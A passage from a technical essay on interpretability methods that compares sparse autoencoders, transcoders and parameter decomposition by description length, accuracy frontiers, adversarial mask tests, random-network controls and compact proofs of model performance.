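This supports a criticism that Arora and colleagues make of *Circuit Tracing*. *Circuit Tracing* chose neurons by how active they were, but a very active neuron may have little effect on the answer. It didn't report results for choosing among all the neurons with the gradient-based method it used for transcoders.

Other benchmarks also give little sign of a general advantage for dictionaries. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has four tasks and five models. One track scores methods for finding circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that the track's 2025 competition used the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size as the score. This score rewards a method for doing well at every size, but a method that is better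 for small circuits can get the same score as one that is better for large circuits. The track compares ways of choosing components, so it doesn't settle which units are best.

The benchmark's other track tests whether a method can locate a particular variable that the network uses in a task. Mueller and colleagues found that SAE latents were no better at this than the plain entries of the activation vector, which they call neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski report a similar result from Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), who treated thresholded MLP neurons as if they were SAE latents and found that the neurons could match learned dictionaries on standard benchmarks.

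Counting units still leaves out much of a circuit's description length. The agreement circuits keep all the attention layers intact, and a list of neurons omits how they affect one another. When Arora and colleagues added connections, they started from 1,000 neurons with up to 500,000 possible links and needed about 100,000 links for a faithfulness above 0.8. Specifying those links would take roughly 360,000 bits, while naming 200 neurons takes fewer than 5,000 bits. They tested connections only between neurons, so SAE latents or transcoders might need far fewer links even where they need just as many units.

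## Can different kinds of unit be charged in the same bits?

A count of units can leave out most of an account's length, as the links between neurons showed. A fairer comparison would include everything that a receiver needs in order to use the account. If she already has the text and the layers that the account doesn't replace, the ledger has five entries:

- the *dictionary*, which holds the vectors of every unit and which the sender transmits once
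- the *indices* of the units that are active at each position
- the *strengths* of those units, unless the receiver can calculate them
- the *selector*, which is the rule that determines the active units on new text
- the *remaining error*, meaning the extra bits she needs to identify the next token because the replacement model predicts it less well than the original did.

L0 is the number of indices, so it ignores how long each index is and omits the other four entries. The three counts from the comparison of VPD with transcoders partly account for the size of the active units, but they also omit the dictionary and the selector. Ayonrinde and colleagues include indices and strengths but omit the dictionary, as do Bushnaq and colleagues in their grouping formula.

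The remaining error is usually the smallest entry. A CE degradation of 0.23, in natural logarithms, is only 0.33 bits per token.

### Two dictionaries for the four-layer model

No published comparison counts all the bits. The figures in the following example are therefore calculated here from the dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues give for their 67-million-parameter model. They trained transcoders with "4k" and "32k" latents, taken here as 4,096 and 32,768. The example assumes that 16 latents are active in each of the four layers and that every number in the dictionary takes 8 bits.

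The order of the active latents doesn't matter, so the sender only has to specify a set. Choosing 16 latents out of 4,096 takes

log₂(4,096 choose 16) ≈ 148 bits

per layer, and choosing 16 out of 32,768 takes about 196. Each latent has 1,536 numbers.

| | 4,096 latents per layer | 32,768 latents per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the four dictionaries | 25 million | 201 million |
| Indices, bits per token | 591 | 783 |
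| Dictionary, bits per token over 1 million tokens | 201 | 1,611 |
| Dictionary, bits per token over 500 million tokens | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| Total over 1 million tokens | 792 | 2,394 |
| Total over 500 million tokens | 591 | 786 |

The larger dictionary adds about 1,409 bits per token when the text is a million tokens long, and fewer than 3 when it is 500 million. At 500 million tokens, the larger dictionary gives a shorter description than the smaller one if it can reach the same accuracy with 11 active latents per layer instead of 16. At a million tokens, its description is always longer, because its extra numbers alone take more bits than the smaller dictionary's entire message.

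The network does not determine the right amount of text. The transcoders were trained on 500 million tokens, but a researcher may want to explain a thousand prompts, or one. The 8 bits per number are also an assumption. At 16 bits, the values in the dictionary rows double and the index row stays the same. Nobody has measured how much precision these dictionaries need.

The table has no row for strengths because the receiver can calculate them. She gets each layer's input by running the replacement model on the text, then uses the reading vectors to calculate the strength of every latent on the list. The sender could instead omit the reading vectors, which make up half the dictionary, and send 64 strengths of 8 bits each, or 512 bits per token. Sending the reading vectors takes fewer bits once the text exceeds about 200,000 tokens for the smaller dictionary, or about 1.6 million for the larger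 one. The shortest way to send an account can therefore differ between two accounts of the same kind.

### The rule that picks the units

In a transcoder, the reading vectors also determine which latents are active. A latent is active if its response to the layer's input is strong enough, so the selection rule adds little more than a threshold to the description.

VPD's selector is a separate transformer, wider and deeper than the network it helps explain. At 8 bits per number, its roughly 540 million parameters take 4.3 billion bits, which is about 4,300 bits per token when spread over a million tokens and about 9 when spread over 500 million.

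To apply the account to new text, a receiver needs the selector and the original network, because the selector takes the network's activations as input. But running the original network already gives her the output that the account is supposed to reproduce. An error-propagating transcoder avoids this circularity because its encoder reads the replacement model's own activations.

The selector also matters because a list of units can itself carry information. About 10,000 VPD subcomponents are in use, and specifying a set of 205 takes about 1,440 bits, while specifying one token out of 50,277 takes under 16. The list therefore has ample room to encode the token the network has to predict. Unlike the network itself, VPD's selector has access to that token, because its attention covers later positions as well as earlier ones.

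In an extreme case, an account could have one unit for each token in the vocabulary, with each unit writing only its own token to the output. The selector could then run the original network and activate the unit for the most likely token. L0 would be 1 and the account would always match the network's top prediction, but the selector would do all the computation. VPD's random and adversarial masks work against this, but the bits in the list still measure how much information the selector passes on, not how much computation it took to produce that information.

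### Adding length to error

The remaining error is also in bits, but adding it to the other entries doesn't work if the sender has to list units for every token. The list takes more bits than it saves, so the empty account has the lowest total. Identifying the next token takes log₂50,277 ≈ 15.6 bits with a uniform guess, and 3.9 on average with the original network's predictions. Even a perfect account therefore saves only 11.7 bits per token, while naming 16 latents in a single layer takes 148. The possible saving is also limited if the error is measured as KL divergence, because the divergence between a uniform guess and any distribution over the vocabulary is at most 15.6 bits.

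The imbalance is even greater when useful accounts are compared with each other. In the clean-input test, doubling the active latents from 16 to 32 per layer lowered the CE degradation from about 0.23 to 0.18, which saved 0.07 bits per token but made the four lists at least 470 bits longer. A researcher who thinks this improvement is worthwhile is treating one bit of better prediction as worth more than 6,000 bits of extra list length.

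One way to fix the sum is to include the selector in the account. The receiver can then compute the lists from the text, so the total contains only the one-time entries and the remaining error. But this version favours the original network. A neuron and a transcoder latent each have 1,536 numbers, so a transcoder with more latents than the layer has neurons takes more bits than the layer it replaces. The four original MLPs hold about 19 million numbers and have no error. Even the smaller transcoders hold 25 million and have some error, so the original MLPs have the smaller total however long the text is. VPD's selector alone has 28 times as many numbers as the MLPs.

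Minimizing the sum of description length and error therefore selects either an empty explanation or the original network, depending on whether the length includes the lists. To compare decompositions between these extremes, researchers have to measure length and error separately and plot the tradeoff as a frontier.

### Does a universal language remove the choice of code?

Algorithmic information theory offers a measure of length that seems not to depend on a particular code. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. This depends on the programming language, but only up to a point. If U and V are *universal* languages, meaning that each can express any computation, then

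|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

for every string x, where c depends on the two languages and not on x. This is the *invariance theorem*. The proof is short. To turn a program in V into one in U, put an interpreter for V, written in U, in front of it. The program grows by the length of the interpreter, whatever x is. The same argument works in the other direction.

The constant matters little when x is much longer than the interpreter, but that isn't the case for explanations of a single network. One language could include the smaller transcoder dictionary in its standard library, while another could include VPD's subcomponents and selector. Each language would make the decomposition in its own library look short. An interpreter would have to supply whatever the other language lacks. At 8 bits per number, and without further compression, this is about 200 million bits in one direction and more than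 4 billion in the other.

Using more text doesn't make the constant negligible. Once the receiver has the text, a program that contains the network can reproduce all of its outputs, however many there are. The network's 67 million parameters take about 540 million bits when stored as 8-bit numbers. Apart from rounding errors, this is roughly the most complex the network's behaviour can be, and the constant can be just as large.

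The theorem also doesn't cover the codes that researchers use. It applies to the shortest program, which no general procedure can find, while a code for lists of latents is far from universal. Two such codes can differ by an amount that grows with every token. Naming the small transcoder's 64 active latents one by one takes 768 bits per token, compared with 591 for naming them as a set. Over 500 million tokens, the difference is almost 90 billion bits.

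### The ideal frontier

In the 1970s Andrei Kolmogorov proposed a way to keep the length of a model separate from how well it fits. He treated a model of a string x as a finite set S that contains x. Describing the set takes K(S) bits, and picking x out of it takes another log₂|S|. His *structure function* is

h(α) = min log₂|S|, over all sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ α.

It gives the number of bits of detail that remain after the best description of at most α bits.

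For example, let x be a string of 1,000 binary digits with 100 ones in random places. The set of all 1,000-digit strings takes few bits to describe but leaves 1,000 bits of detail. Specifying that exactly 100 digits are ones takes about 10 more bits and leaves 464 bits of detail. The rest has no pattern, so each further bit of description removes only about one bit of detail. The curve bends at the point where the description has captured the pattern and only noise remains.

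An interpretability frontier has the same form, with the length of the account replacing K(S) and the remaining error replacing log₂|S|. The structure function does not depend on a choice of neurons, latents or subcomponents as units, and it requires no weighting of length against error. No account in a given language could do better than this ideal curve.

Nobody can compute the curve in general. Researchers can show that one account improves on another, but they usually can't show that it is the best possible. Changing the language can also shift the curve sideways by as much as the invariance constant, so a bend narrower than that constant may not be meaningful.

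A larger difference is in the slope. On the ideal curve, an extra bit of description always removes about one bit of detail or more, because the sender can split any set in half and say which half contains x. On the transcoder frontier, 470 extra bits of description removed 0.07 bits of detail. The measured frontier is much flatter because the sender may only list active units. If she could say anything, she would just name the next token. This restriction makes the frontier informative about the network, but it also reintroduces an assumption about the right kind of unit.

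Bushnaq and colleagues suggest a way to measure more of a restricted frontier. A future selector could predict how much weight on brevity it would take to drop each subcomponent from the list. One decomposition would then provide accounts of every length, from a rough summary to a full reproduction of the network. Their current selector gives each subcomponent an importance between 0 and 1, but this achieves the goal only partly because training pushes the selector towards a yes-or-no answer.

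### Giving every unit the same form

If all units had the same shape, the dictionary and index entries would be directly comparable. *Weights Read and Write Features* achieves this for transcoders and parameter subcomponents. It describes both as a sum over rank-one pieces,

ŷ = Σ g (v·x) u

where v reads from the input x, u writes to the output, and g says whether the piece is in use. For a transcoder, v is the latent's row in the encoder, u is its row in the decoder, and g is 1 when v·x is positive and 0 otherwise, leaving out biases. In VPD, g comes from the separate selector.

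In the paper's experiments, every method uses the same number of pieces for a given matrix, with an average of 32 active. With 36,864 pieces, as for Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, specifying a set of 32 takes about 368 bits for each method. The dictionaries are also the same size, so the selectors account for most of the remaining difference in length. The transcoder's selector adds no parameters beyond the dictionary. VPD's selector is a transformer with about 100 million parameters, not counting its input layer. The paper's own method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), selects pieces with a separate encoder that also learns to represent the activations. For Gemma-2-2B, this encoder has about 85 million parameters.

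The extra numbers sometimes seem to help. On the intruder test, ASPD scored 0.62 against the transcoder's 0.29 for Gemma-2-2B, and 0.68 against 0.54 for GPT-2 Small. For Qwen-3-8B, the transcoder scored 0.60 and ASPD 0.57, a difference within the margin of error. All of these accounts would count as equally long if compared by L0.

Units written in the same form can still be different kinds of claim about the network, because only VPD requires its pieces to sum to the original matrix and to be removable when unimportant. When the researchers added such requirements to the transcoder's training, its results generally got worse. They could test random combinations by switching inactive latents back on, but they couldn't add VPD's adversarial loss without meaningfully changing the transcoder's architecture.

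The correspondence also applies to one weight matrix at a time. An ordinary transcoder replaces a whole MLP, which has two or more matrices with a nonlinear function between them, so its latents are not pieces of any single matrix.

### Shrinking the dictionary

Another approach is to make the dictionary so small that including it in the description length makes little difference. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, trains SAEs in which each latent's decoder vector has only d nonzero entries. A random mask fixes their positions before training, and the encoder reuses the decoder's numbers. For one layer of Qwen2.5-3B with 16,384 latents, setting d to 7 reduces the decoder from 33.6 million learned numbers to about 115,000, a factor of 293.

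Mendoza-Smith measures accuracy as *CE recovered*, where 1 matches the original network and 0 is no better than zeroing the layer's activations. The small decoder scores 0.828, 84 per cent of the ordinary SAE's 0.983. At 8 bits per number, it saves about 267 bits per token when the saving is spread over a million tokens, but only half a bit when spread over 500 million.

The number of latents doesn't change, so the index bits don't either. This matters when comparing with ordinary SAEs that have the same number of learned decoder values but fewer latents. In the table below, 64 latents are active in every case. The index bits are calculated from the dictionary sizes, and the other figures come from the paper.

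| Decoder for Qwen2.5-3B | Learned numbers | Index bits per token | CE recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 latents, 30 entries each | 0.49 million | 600 | 0.894 |
| 240 latents, all entries | 0.49 million | 197 | 0.906 |
| 16,384 latents, 102 entries each | 1.67 million | 600 | 0.919 |
| 816 latents, all entries | 1.67 million | 319 | 0.945 |

On this model, the ordinary SAEs are slightly more accurate and their lists are much shorter. On the much smaller Pythia-70M, the sparse decoders recovered 0.10 to 0.21 more at the same number of learned values. But a shorter account may be less useful to a person. An SAE with 240 latents for a 2,048-dimensional activation space can hardly give each concept its own latent. The sparsest decoders have a similar problem. On Pythia-70M, two language models rated latents with seven entries 2.83 out of 5 for coherence, compared with 3.59 for ordinary latents.

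Changing the selector can reverse which decomposition is more accurate. Mendoza-Smith replaced the trained encoders with orthogonal matching pursuit, a search that adds one latent at a time and refits the strengths after each addition. With it, the sparse decoder with 30 entries per latent reached 0.914 and the 240-latent SAE reached 0.909. The search takes only a few lines to state, so it adds almost nothing to the account's length. But it processes about 13,000 tokens per second, compared with 1.8 million for the trained encoder, and description length doesn't include this difference in running time.

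Even the size of a dictionary depends on what the code includes. For Pythia-70M, an ordinary SAE's file is 68 times as large as that of the version with seven entries per latent. About half of the smaller file records the positions of the nonzero entries, which a program could regenerate from a random seed. The ordinary SAE's file includes a separate encoder, which it wouldn't need if it reused its decoder as the smaller version does. Depending on these two choices, the ratio ranges from 34 to 126.

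### A ranking that survives a change of code

To rank two accounts independently of the code, researchers would first have to specify what the receiver already has and what she wants to do. They could then vary whatever that leaves open, such as the precision of the numbers, the amount of text and how the lists are coded. The ranking is robust if one frontier stays ahead under every reasonable combination. If changing the code moves the frontiers by more than the gap between them, the ranking isn't robust.

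VPD's lead over transcoders trained on squared error passes part of this test. Suppose VPD uses eight subcomponents in each of an MLP's two matrices. Specifying which ones, out of the full starting dictionaries, takes about 157 bits, close to the 148 bits needed to specify 16 of a transcoder's 4,096 latents. Ranking these accounts by index bits is therefore nearly the same as ranking them by active units per MLP output. VPD was ahead on active units, so it would probably also be ahead on index bits, especially since most of its subcomponents are never used and a code could leave them out.

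The lead should therefore hold for a receiver who wants finished lists for a large body of text. If she wants to apply the account to new text, she also needs the selector, whose 4.3 billion bits reverse the ranking when the text is short. Those bits are less than a tenth of the smaller transcoders' index bits only after about 73 million tokens. This comparison still leaves out the original network, which she needs to run the selector.

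## Can the account with the better curve still be wrong about the network?

An account with the better curve can still be wrong about the network. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a decomposition that reproduces every training output exactly with one active component per input, although its components have nothing to do with how the network works. For each input x, they construct a parameter component θₓ that gives the right output when used alone. This component has a causal importance of 1 on x and 0 on every other input. One further component, with a causal importance of 0 on every input, makes all the components sum to the original weights. The result is a lookup table with an L0 of 1 and no error, so no account can have a better curve.

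For a single weight matrix, the construction takes one line. If the matrix W receives the activations a on some input, then the rank-one matrix

θ = (Wa)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

turns a into Wa, exactly as W does.

### Which tests exclude a lookup table?

Like the lookup table of activation vectors, this table of rank-one matrices does badly on long texts once the description length includes the dictionary. The table needs a new set of matrices for every position, one for each of the four-layer model's 24 weight matrices. Each set takes 55,296 numbers, or about 440,000 bits at 8 bits per number. VPD's 38,912 subcomponents take about 970 million bits in total, not counting the selector. The table therefore becomes longer than VPD's account at about 2,200 tokens, but on shorter texts the table is both shorter and more accurate.

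Testing on held-out text also rules out the table, but a less extreme version could pass both tests. Suppose someone sorts similar inputs into groups and invents one component per group. Most new inputs will resemble an existing group, so the dictionary can stop growing. The account is no longer exact, but it may still have a good curve.

A stricter test removes the inactive components in every possible combination. Suppose a network consists only of the two-by-two identity matrix I, and its inputs are a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8). An invented decomposition splits I into aaᵀ, bbᵀ and the remainder I − aaᵀ − bbᵀ. For input a, the correct output is (1, 0).

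| Components in use | Output for input a |
|---|---|
| aaᵀ | (1, 0) |
| All three | (1, 0) |
| aaᵀ and bbᵀ | (1.36, 0.48) |
| aaᵀ and the leftover | (0.64, −0.48) |

The two inactive components' contributions cancel, so the output is right when both are present or both are absent, but wrong when only one is present. APD's training loss would not have penalized this error, because it removes all the inactive components together.

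Bushnaq and colleagues also want this robustness so that they can combine explanations of single inputs into explanations of many. If one set of components explains the output on x₁ and another explains it on x₂, the network should still work on both inputs when it uses all the components from both sets. The lookup table fails this test too, because aaᵀ and bbᵀ together give the wrong output for both a and b.

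### How hard should the adversary try?

Nobody can check every combination of thousands of subcomponents, so Bushnaq and colleagues search for harmful ones. An adversary adjusts the values of r in the masks step by step to raise the KL divergence, as in VPD's training, but in this test it must use the same values for all 128 sequences in a batch.

| Adversary's steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
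| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, random values of r on random subsets of the matrices give about 0.24. Guessing every token with equal probability would give at most 10.8, so after 160 steps the masked network does far worse than that. The adversary does all this damage by weakening subcomponents that VPD rates as partly or wholly unimportant. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the decomposition is somewhat robust to about 20 steps and not at all robust to 160. They suspect that better training could make it much more robust.

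Training against an adversary helps. Without it, Bushnaq and colleagues found that an adversary could make the loss worse than random. Their control, which differed from the main decomposition only in lacking the adversarial loss, had a higher cross-entropy loss, especially when r was small and the unimportant subcomponents were nearly absent. One likely reason is that random masks almost never remove nearly everything at once, because the values of r average one half over thousands of subcomponents. Small values of r are close to the condition that a frontier measures, in which only the important units remain, so adversarial training may improve the curve as well as the robustness.

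However, Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness. In some theoretical models of superposition, a network contains more circuits than neurons, and each unused circuit adds a little noise to the output. Suppose 10,000 unused circuits each add 1 or −1 at random. Their sum typically has a magnitude of around 100, which the network can tolerate. If an adversary removes only the circuits that add −1, the sum becomes about 5,000. To pass such a test, an account would have to list thousands of circuits that the network barely uses.

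The adversary must use the same mask for a whole batch because a circuit's noise is positive on some inputs and negative on others, so a shared mask should do serious damage only if the decomposition has a systematic fault. With enough steps, though, the adversary may still fit the noise in one batch. Applying its mask to fresh text would help distinguish the two cases. A mask that exploits a systematic fault would do similar damage there, while one fitted to noise would do much less.

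The test therefore has free parameters, including the number of steps, the size of each step, the number of inputs that share a mask and the divergence that counts as failure. Bushnaq and colleagues have no fully satisfying way to set them, but suggest considering which removals a person might make and on which inputs. For example, someone erasing a model's knowledge of biology needs the edited model to behave normally on other subjects, and is unlikely to choose a mask that happens to match the noise on those subjects. This is reasonable, but it makes what counts as passing depend on the user's purpose, much like the tolerance in the constrained form of the MDL score.

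A researcher could still test two decompositions against the same adversary without setting a pass mark, and plot divergence against the number of steps for each. This would work for subcomponents and neurons, because the original network contains the inactive ones of both kinds and the researcher can restore any fraction of them. A transcoder's inactive latents have a strength of zero, so there is nothing to remove, and the researcher would first have to decide how strongly to switch them on.

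### Splitting and consistency between runs

The lookup table with one component per group of inputs is an extreme case of feature splitting. Splitting does little harm to a transcoder's accuracy because inactive latents add nothing to the output. In VPD, random and adversarial masks would switch some of the narrow copies back on. Their combined output would then be too large and point in the wrong direction.

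Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by giving VPD half, twice and four times its usual number of subcomponents. In every case, between 6,500 and 7,000 of them were active at least once per million tokens, and L0 and accuracy stayed about the same. The transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all their latents whether they had about 4,000 or 32,000.

They also compared the units' writing vectors, counting a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match. In the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57.0 per cent of latents had more than one match in the larger one. Between the smallest and largest VPD dictionaries, only 2.7 per cent of subcomponents did. The low VPD figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because even when two VPD runs differ only in their random seed, the best match for a writing vector has an average similarity of 0.48, so many subcomponents probably have no match above 0.5. The steady number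 of active subcomponents is more convincing, although a wrong decomposition could also have a steady number.

Whole subcomponents are even less similar between seeds than their vectors are. The similarity between two rank-one matrices is the similarity between their reading vectors multiplied by the similarity between their writing vectors, so two moderate similarities give a low product. The average best match was 0.28 for whole subcomponents, up from 0.01 before training, and 0.32 for grouped components. Cross-layer transcoders scored 0.61 when trained on squared error and 0.35 when trained on the network's output.

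Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give these figures. A network may have many equally faithful decompositions, in which case different seeds could lead to different correct answers, and a researcher couldn't treat one run's subcomponents as the network's only mechanisms. High agreement wouldn't prove much either. Training may keep returning to the same units, as it does with transcoder latents that resemble neurons, because they conveniently reduce squared error.

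### Tests where the parts are known

Researchers can check units directly only when they know the right ones in advance. The main test cases for APD and SPD were toy models with known mechanisms. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, parameter decomposition can identify these mechanisms, including ones that are in superposition, need several dimensions, or don't line up with neurons, attention heads or layers. SPD produced spurious splits when its penalty on causal importance was too strong, but Bushnaq and colleagues later found that the splits largely disappeared once they stopped masks from going below zero.

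Success on toy models is limited evidence about language models. Random masks were enough in many toy settings, but their weaknesses in larger models led Bushnaq and colleagues to add an adversary.

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) provides a more realistic test, using a five-layer language model trained on children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight strongest on each token, so its output is a sum of at most eight known writing vectors. Labels written by a language model scored 0.866 for these neurons and 0.605 for the neurons of an ordinary model with the same loss. Guessing scores 0.5.

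They then trained SAEs and transcoders, each with 8,192 latents, to reproduce the output of the middle layer's MLP. In the table, error is normalised squared error, and recovery is the average similarity between each true writing vector and the closest learned one. The Matryoshka design trains nested dictionaries of several sizes together.

| Design | Active latents | SAE error | SAE recovery | Transcoder error | Transcoder recovery |
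|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 4 | 0.0681 | 0.378 | 0.0237 | 0.661 |
| TopK | 8 | 0.0358 | 0.464 | 0.0094 | 0.709 |
| TopK | 16 | 0.0247 | 0.469 | 0.0068 | 0.720 |
| BatchTopK | 8 | 0.0451 | 0.411 | 0.0099 | 0.701 |
| Matryoshka | 8 | 0.0528 | 0.365 | 0.0361 | 0.559 |

The TopK SAE with eight active latents had the correct size and sparsity, and its decoder could have matched the true writing vectors exactly, but its recovery was only 0.464.

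Ranking the ten accounts by error gives nearly the same order as ranking them by recovery, with a rank correlation of 0.95. The transcoder is better on both measures in every row. But accounts with similar errors can differ greatly in recovery. The TopK SAE with eight active latents has almost the same error as the Matryoshka transcoder, so they would be tied on a frontier, but the transcoder recovers clearly more. With 16 active latents, the SAE has a lower error than the Matryoshka transcoder and still recovers less.

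The test suits transcoders because they have the same form as the MLP. Both read their input along many directions, keep the strongest responses and write the corresponding vectors. Korznikov and colleagues reply that transcoders also won when their number of active latents or their selection rule differed from the MLP's. But those transcoders still read the MLP's input, which the SAE never receives. The experiment didn't include parameter decomposition, so it can't show whether VPD would recover the neurons better.

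On artificial data, accounts at the same point on a frontier can differ much more. The experiment with 3,200 known directions, from the paper on partly random SAEs by Korznikov and colleagues, also included a fourth design, TopK. It explained as much of the variance as the other three designs but recovered 43 per cent of the directions, compared with their 7 to 9 per cent. All four had the correct dictionary size and a target L0 of 20. They mainly recovered the most common directions, since missing a rare direction adds little to the average error. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them, but BatchTopK found close matches for only three directions.

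A measure of recovery that compares each true direction with its closest latent can match the same latent to several directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data, therefore matches latents and directions one to one. It also measures what fraction of latents track distinct directions.

Comparing directions alone is also not enough. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same artificial data to test evaluation methods on deliberately damaged SAEs. In one, the researchers shuffle the writing vectors among the latents. The dictionary still contains the same directions, so a score based only on directions does not change, even though the latents now write the wrong vectors. A researcher therefore has to check both when each latent fires and which direction it has.

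### The wrong number of active units

The choice of L0 can make an SAE learn the wrong units. In *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on toy data with an average of 11 active concepts per input. The SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the true concepts exactly. With an L0 of 18, some latents mixed concepts, but many were still correct. With an L0 of 5, every latent was affected, and latents for common concepts were especially likely to include parts of correlated concepts. In a smaller example with a true L0 of 2, lowering the SAE's L0 to 1.8 caused mixing.

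Mixing two concepts in one latent can improve the curve. Suppose one latent has to cover every input that contains concept A, and half of those inputs also contain concept B. The two concepts have perpendicular directions and a strength of 1. If the latent points exactly along A, its squared error is 0 when A occurs alone and 1 when B is also present, an average of 0.5. Tilting the latent about 32 degrees towards B raises the first error to 0.28 but lowers the second to 0.11, so the average falls to 0.19, while the number of bits needed to name the latent stays the same.

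The units can change from one point on a frontier to another. At low L0, the most accurate dictionary may mix concepts, and the curve doesn't show the L0 at which the mixing stops. For a real network, nobody knows whether there is a true L0, or what it is.

### Networks and dictionaries with random parts

A random-network control tests whether a good score depends on anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues randomised their language models in three ways. They replaced all the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, did the same but kept the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens), or used the weights from before training. In many settings, SAEs reconstructed the random networks' activations about as well as the trained networks'. Reconstruction was often far worse in another control, which gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred.

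An SAE's account of a random network can be correct, because the network still transforms its inputs and the SAE may describe the resulting activations accurately. Heap and colleagues suggest that the text itself has sparse structure that random weights preserve or even amplify, though they leave the cause open. Whatever the cause, a low reconstruction error is weak evidence that the units reflect learned computation.

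The control works less well with CE degradation. A random network predicts text very badly with or without the SAE, so the change in its loss means little. KL divergence would work better because it compares the network's outputs with and without the SAE, however poor the predictions are.

Another measure did separate the trained networks from the random ones. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained networks but not of the random ones. One would expect such an increase if later layers represent more abstract concepts.

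Randomising the dictionary tests the units more directly. Korznikov and colleagues trained partly random SAEs that explained 79 per cent of the variance, compared with 85 per cent for fully trained ones. The partly random SAEs scored 0.69 on sparse probing, against 0.72 for the fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of whether editing latents changes specific facts. Reconstruction separated the two kinds of SAE better than editing did, so an intervention isn't necessarily a stricter test.

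These SAEs were only partly random. One version let each writing vector move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. Under that limit, a vector that starts at right angles to a real concept can reach a similarity of 0.6 with it. The small gap in scores might therefore mean that the tests are weak, or that a limited amount of learning is enough to score nearly as well.

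### Which errors can a frontier expose?

If an account leaves out something the network needs on many inputs, its error will be high however plausible its units look, so the omission is easy to see on the frontier. The table lists the errors that are harder to see.

| Error | Effect on the frontier | Test that can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| A separate unit for every input | Looks perfect unless the length includes the dictionary | Held-out text, or restoring inactive units in combination |
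| Narrow copies of a broad unit | Longer indices and a larger dictionary, but often a lower error | Training with more units, or restoring inactive ones |
| Layers that correct one another's errors | Lower error under the training protocol | Changing the protocol |
| Units that mix concepts | Lower error at low L0 | Data or networks with known parts |
| Missing rare concepts | Hardly any | Data or networks with known parts |
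| Structure that comes from the text | Can look as good as learned structure | Random networks |

Testing on held-out text is easiest and works for any kind of unit, but it catches only accounts that fail to generalise. Interventions on a real network can reveal hidden faults in an account, although researchers have to decide what removing or restoring a unit means for each decomposition. Checking an account against known parts is the most direct test, but someone has to build the network or the data around those parts. An account that recovers neurons in a network designed to have meaningful ones may do worse in a network whose computation is spread across many neurons.

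## Can an explanation be scored without naming its units?

Two methods score an explanation by how well it lets someone work out the network's performance, so they don't need to define what it means to remove or restore a unit. Researchers using *compact proofs* turn the explanation into a proof that the network reaches at least a certain accuracy, and measure how much computation is needed to check it. Those using *surprise accounting* turn the explanation into an estimate and count bits. Either method can, in principle, accept an explanation made of any kind of parts.

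### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has one attention head and no MLP, and their average accuracy is 99.92 per cent. There are only 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can prove a network's exact accuracy by running it on all of them. This takes about 2⁴⁷ floating-point operations (FLOPs), meaning single additions or multiplications. At the other extreme, proving that the accuracy is at least zero takes no computation.

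A proof between these extremes has two parts. The first is a program C that reads the network's weights θ and returns a number. The second is a mathematical argument that

C(θ) ≤ accuracy(θ)

for every possible setting of the weights. Running C on a particular network then gives a lower bound on its accuracy. The argument is short compared with the record of the run, so Gross and colleagues use the FLOPs in the run as the length of the proof. They measure tightness by dividing the bound by the true accuracy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi see this as a way to evaluate any explanation of a network's mechanisms, including one that researchers found by other methods.

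Understanding a network helps shorten the run. In all 151 networks, the attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to into the output. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller number, and the order of the inputs has little effect.

One proof uses a convexity property of attention to replace each input with simpler ones. Take the input (5, 20, 41, 30), where 41 is the largest number and 30 is the last. If the network is right on every input that ends in 30, has 41 as its largest number, and has only 5s or only 20s in any other places, then it is also right on the original input. The program therefore only has to check combinations of three numbers instead of four. Another 100 proofs avoid checking even these combinations by finding the worst case for separate parts of the network and adding the results. The table shows a selection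 of the proofs, with averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | FLOPs | Proven accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Check three-number combinations | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Treat parts separately | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| The same, without averaging | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Treat parts separately, with simplified attention scores | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |

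The averaging in the third row is a small change, but it has a large effect. Suppose two terms depend on a number y, and the second is 10 when the first is 0, and 0 when the first is 10. Their sum is always 10, but a program that minimises each term separately gets a total of 0, because it uses a different y for each. If the second term depends on little besides y, the program can add that term's average for each y to the first term before minimising. It then has to minimise separately only the small variation around that average.

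Plotting FLOPs against tightness gives a frontier like those for replacement models, but the accuracy axis differs. The bound is on how well the original network performs its task, while a replacement model is scored by comparing it with the original network.

### Does a shorter proof reflect more understanding?

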